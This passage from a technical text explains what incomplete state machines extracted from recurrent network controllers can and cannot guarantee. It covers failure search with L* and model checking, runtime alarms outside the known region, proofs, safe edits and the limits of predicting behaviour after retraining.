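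When transitions are random, a gap can turn a probability into a range. Suppose a controller reaches its goal inside the known region with probability 0.90 and leaves the region before reaching it with probability 0.02. Its total chance of success is between 0.90 and 0.92. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Incomplete Models* (2017) also deals with random systems, using three-valued logic with "unknown" as the third value.

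All these conclusions assume that the known entries are correct for every hidden vector that counts as the given state. Recorded runs show this only for the vectors that occurred. For the every-second-signal network, we can prove it for a whole region. Let s = u + v. We count the network as armed if s is between 0.9 and 1.1, and we count an output above 0.5 as an action. When a signal arrives, the output equals s, so the network acts. The new value of s is |s − 1|, which is at most 0.1, so the network is close to "waiting". Such proofs are harder for large networks. Carr and colleagues note that existing solvers for such problems take exponentially more time as the number of variables grows and work only with ReLU units.

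### Predicting actions on known paths

To predict what the controller will do next, an engineer needs only correct entries for the path it takes. If the every-second-signal controller is waiting and two signals arrive next, the engineer can predict both actions from the incomplete table. If a pause follows the first signal, the engineer can't predict any further because that entry is missing.

The engineer also has to know the inputs, so predicting several steps ahead in a closed loop requires a model of the environment. This is easy for Sokoban because the game's rules are exact. The route predictions described earlier didn't need a complete program for the network.

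### Finding a failure and replaying it on the network

An extracted machine can reveal a failure in the network even if it matches the network badly. The engineer must specify precisely which behaviour is forbidden, and a model checker then looks for an input sequence that makes the machine produce this behaviour. The engineer runs the sequence on the network, which requires a way to choose the network's inputs. If the network produces the forbidden behaviour too, the failure is real. If it doesn't, the machine is wrong about this sequence, and the engineer can use the sequence to improve the machine.

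Khmelnitsky and colleagues combine this idea with L\*, the algorithm that learns a machine by asking the network about strings. They check every machine that L\* proposes, not just the final one. They compared this with random testing and with extracting a machine first and then checking it. The tests used 30 LSTM networks and 138 specifications, with a limit of ten minutes for each.

| Method | Specifications with a mistake found | Average time | Average length of failing string |
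|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 122 | 92 s | 111 |
| Extract first, then check | 30 | 444 s | 7 |
| Check every proposed machine | 109 | 21 s | 11 |

Random testing found the most mistakes, although it took more than four times as long as checking every proposed machine. It may have found so many partly because the networks only had to exceed 95% accuracy on their training data, so many of their mistakes were probably common enough to turn up by chance. Rare mistakes would be harder to find with random strings.

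The loops in an extracted machine can also show how a failure generalises. In one case, the network wrongly accepted the string abcee, and the machine had a loop for abce. The network also wrongly accepted every string made by repeating this loop up to 100 times before the last e. In 81 of the 109 cases, at least one loop produced mistakes for more than 20 of the 100 repetition counts. Knowing the loop gives a programmer a better idea of the underlying error than a single random string of 111 symbols does.

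Even a crude machine can help find a network's mistakes. The researchers also trained seven networks to recognise chains of contact between people, as in tracing an infection. The networks were about 99% accurate in tests. For each one, a machine with two states was enough to find a pair of people whom the network wrongly accepted as contacts.

A search that finds no failure shows little unless the machine is known to match the network. For controllers, replaying a failure also requires a simulator of the environment. Khmelnitsky and colleagues leave this extension to future work.

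### Raising an alarm outside the known region

An alarm needs only a fast test for whether the controller is still inside the known region, even if we don't know what the controller does outside it. For the every-second-signal network, the alarm could go off if the input is neither 0 nor 1, or if s is more than 0.1 away from both 0 and 1. If a half-strength signal arrives while the network is waiting, the first condition detects the signal and the second detects its effect, s = 0.5. With the incomplete table above, a pause in the "armed" state should also trigger the alarm.

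The test must be able to reject inputs. The encoders used for the Atari machines assign a code to every image, and an unfamiliar image can get the same code as a familiar one. So an engineer would also have to check how closely the image resembles the images recorded for that code.

The alarm must also come before the action takes effect, and it must be rare enough for people to take it seriously. A controller that makes ten decisions per second and leaves the known region with probability 0.001 at each will trigger an alarm every 100 seconds on average. No alarm occurs when the controller is inside the known region but the table is wrong.

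Another option is to run the machine alongside the network and raise an alarm when their actions differ. This needs no access to the hidden state, but the alarm can come late. For example, if the network loses its memory of the first signal during a pause, its actions still match the machine's until the next signal arrives.

### Running the machine with the network as a fallback

An engineer could let the extracted machine control the system while its entries are known and switch to the network when it reaches an unknown one. The switch is difficult because the network needs a hidden state that fits what has happened so far. The safest solution is to run the network continuously on the same observations and ignore its actions until they are needed. This saves no computation, and the network must also handle observations that result from the machine's actions rather than its own.

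Otherwise, the engineer must store one hidden vector for each machine state and start the network from it. For the every-second-signal network, either form of "armed" would work because the two are interchangeable. But in general, two vectors can behave alike on all known inputs and still react differently to the unfamiliar input that triggered the handover. The machine's state may therefore lack information that the network needs.

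To return control to the machine, the engineer needs a reliable way to tell which machine state the network's hidden vector corresponds to. Guarantees about the machine hold only until the first handover to the network. If the probability of a handover is 0.001 at each step, 63% of 1,000-step runs would include at least one.

### Proving that something never happens

To prove that something never happens, an engineer has to account for every path that could lead to it. Each missing entry in the transition function must be either impossible to reach or harmless whatever it contains. A single missing entry can prevent a proof, as the table of claims shows.

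The environment can make a missing entry unreachable. If signals always arrive in back-to-back pairs, no pause occurs while the controller is armed, so the missing entry for that case doesn't matter. We can then conclude again, from the incomplete table, that the controller never acts without a signal. But this conclusion depends on the signals arriving in pairs, and one lost signal would invalidate it.

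As with the model-checked controllers described earlier, most useful guarantees need a model of the environment even when the transition table is complete, and they apply to the extracted machine but not automatically to the network.

An engineer may not need an extracted machine to verify a network's behavior over a limited number of steps. Khmelnitsky and colleagues describe a 2019 method by Akintunde and colleagues that automatically verifies a recurrent network together with its environment. The method covers only properties that depend on a bounded number of steps, whereas proofs from a finite table can cover runs of any length.

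### Editing without losing a guarantee

To edit a machine safely, an engineer must know which entries each guarantee depends on. Menghi and colleagues developed a tool that calculates this for a partly specified model. When a property holds, the tool returns what they call a topological proof, a part of the model that is sufficient to make the property true. If a later change leaves this part alone, the property still holds, so the engineer doesn't need to check it again.

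One example is a vacuum-cleaning robot with four states: off, idle, moving and cleaning. One requirement is that the robot must be on before it can move. The proof that it meets this requirement depends on four conditions: the robot starts in the "off" state, it is on while moving or cleaning, it does not move while off or idle, and its transitions stay the same. A designer who changes what the robot does in the idle state therefore has to check whether the change lets it move in that state.

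The every-second-signal controller is guaranteed never to act on two successive signals. This guarantee depends on both entries for "waiting" and on the controller returning to "waiting" whenever it acts on a signal. If an engineer edits the controller to discard the first signal when a pause follows, only the entry for "armed, no signal" changes, so the guarantee still holds. Making the controller skip the first signal and act on every later one changes the entry for "armed, signal", which the guarantee depends on, and the edited controller does act on successive signals.

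An engineer can edit an incomplete table if they know the entries behind every guarantee that should still hold after the edit. This works because they can change one entry in a table without changing the others. Changing the network's weights can alter many entries at once, including unknown ones, so the engineer then has to establish again that the network matches the entries on which each guarantee depends.

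### Predicting behaviour after further training

Even a complete transition function isn't enough to predict how a controller will behave after further training. Training changes the weights, and many sets of weights can produce the same function but respond differently to training.

A network with only two weights, a and b, and the output a · b · x is enough to show this. With a = b = 1, the output for x = 1 is 1, and the same is true with a = 3 and b = 1/3. The two networks agree on every input. Suppose we now train both to output 2 for x = 1, using one step of ordinary gradient descent on half the squared error, with a learning rate of 0.1:

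| | Before training | New a | New b | New output for x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.21 |
| Second network | 1 | 3.03 | 0.63 | 1.92 |

One step moves the first network only about a fifth of the way to the target, but takes the second almost all the way. Before training, both networks would yield the same extracted table, so the table couldn't be used to predict this difference.

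Small changes to the weights can also greatly change the extracted machine, as when Blair and Pollack's network suddenly became regular. Papazov and colleagues report that more training does not necessarily help their controllers handle longer inputs.

A prediction would therefore require the controller's weights, the new training data and the training procedure. An engineer who has all of these can instead train a copy of the controller, extract the copy's rule and compare it with the old table.
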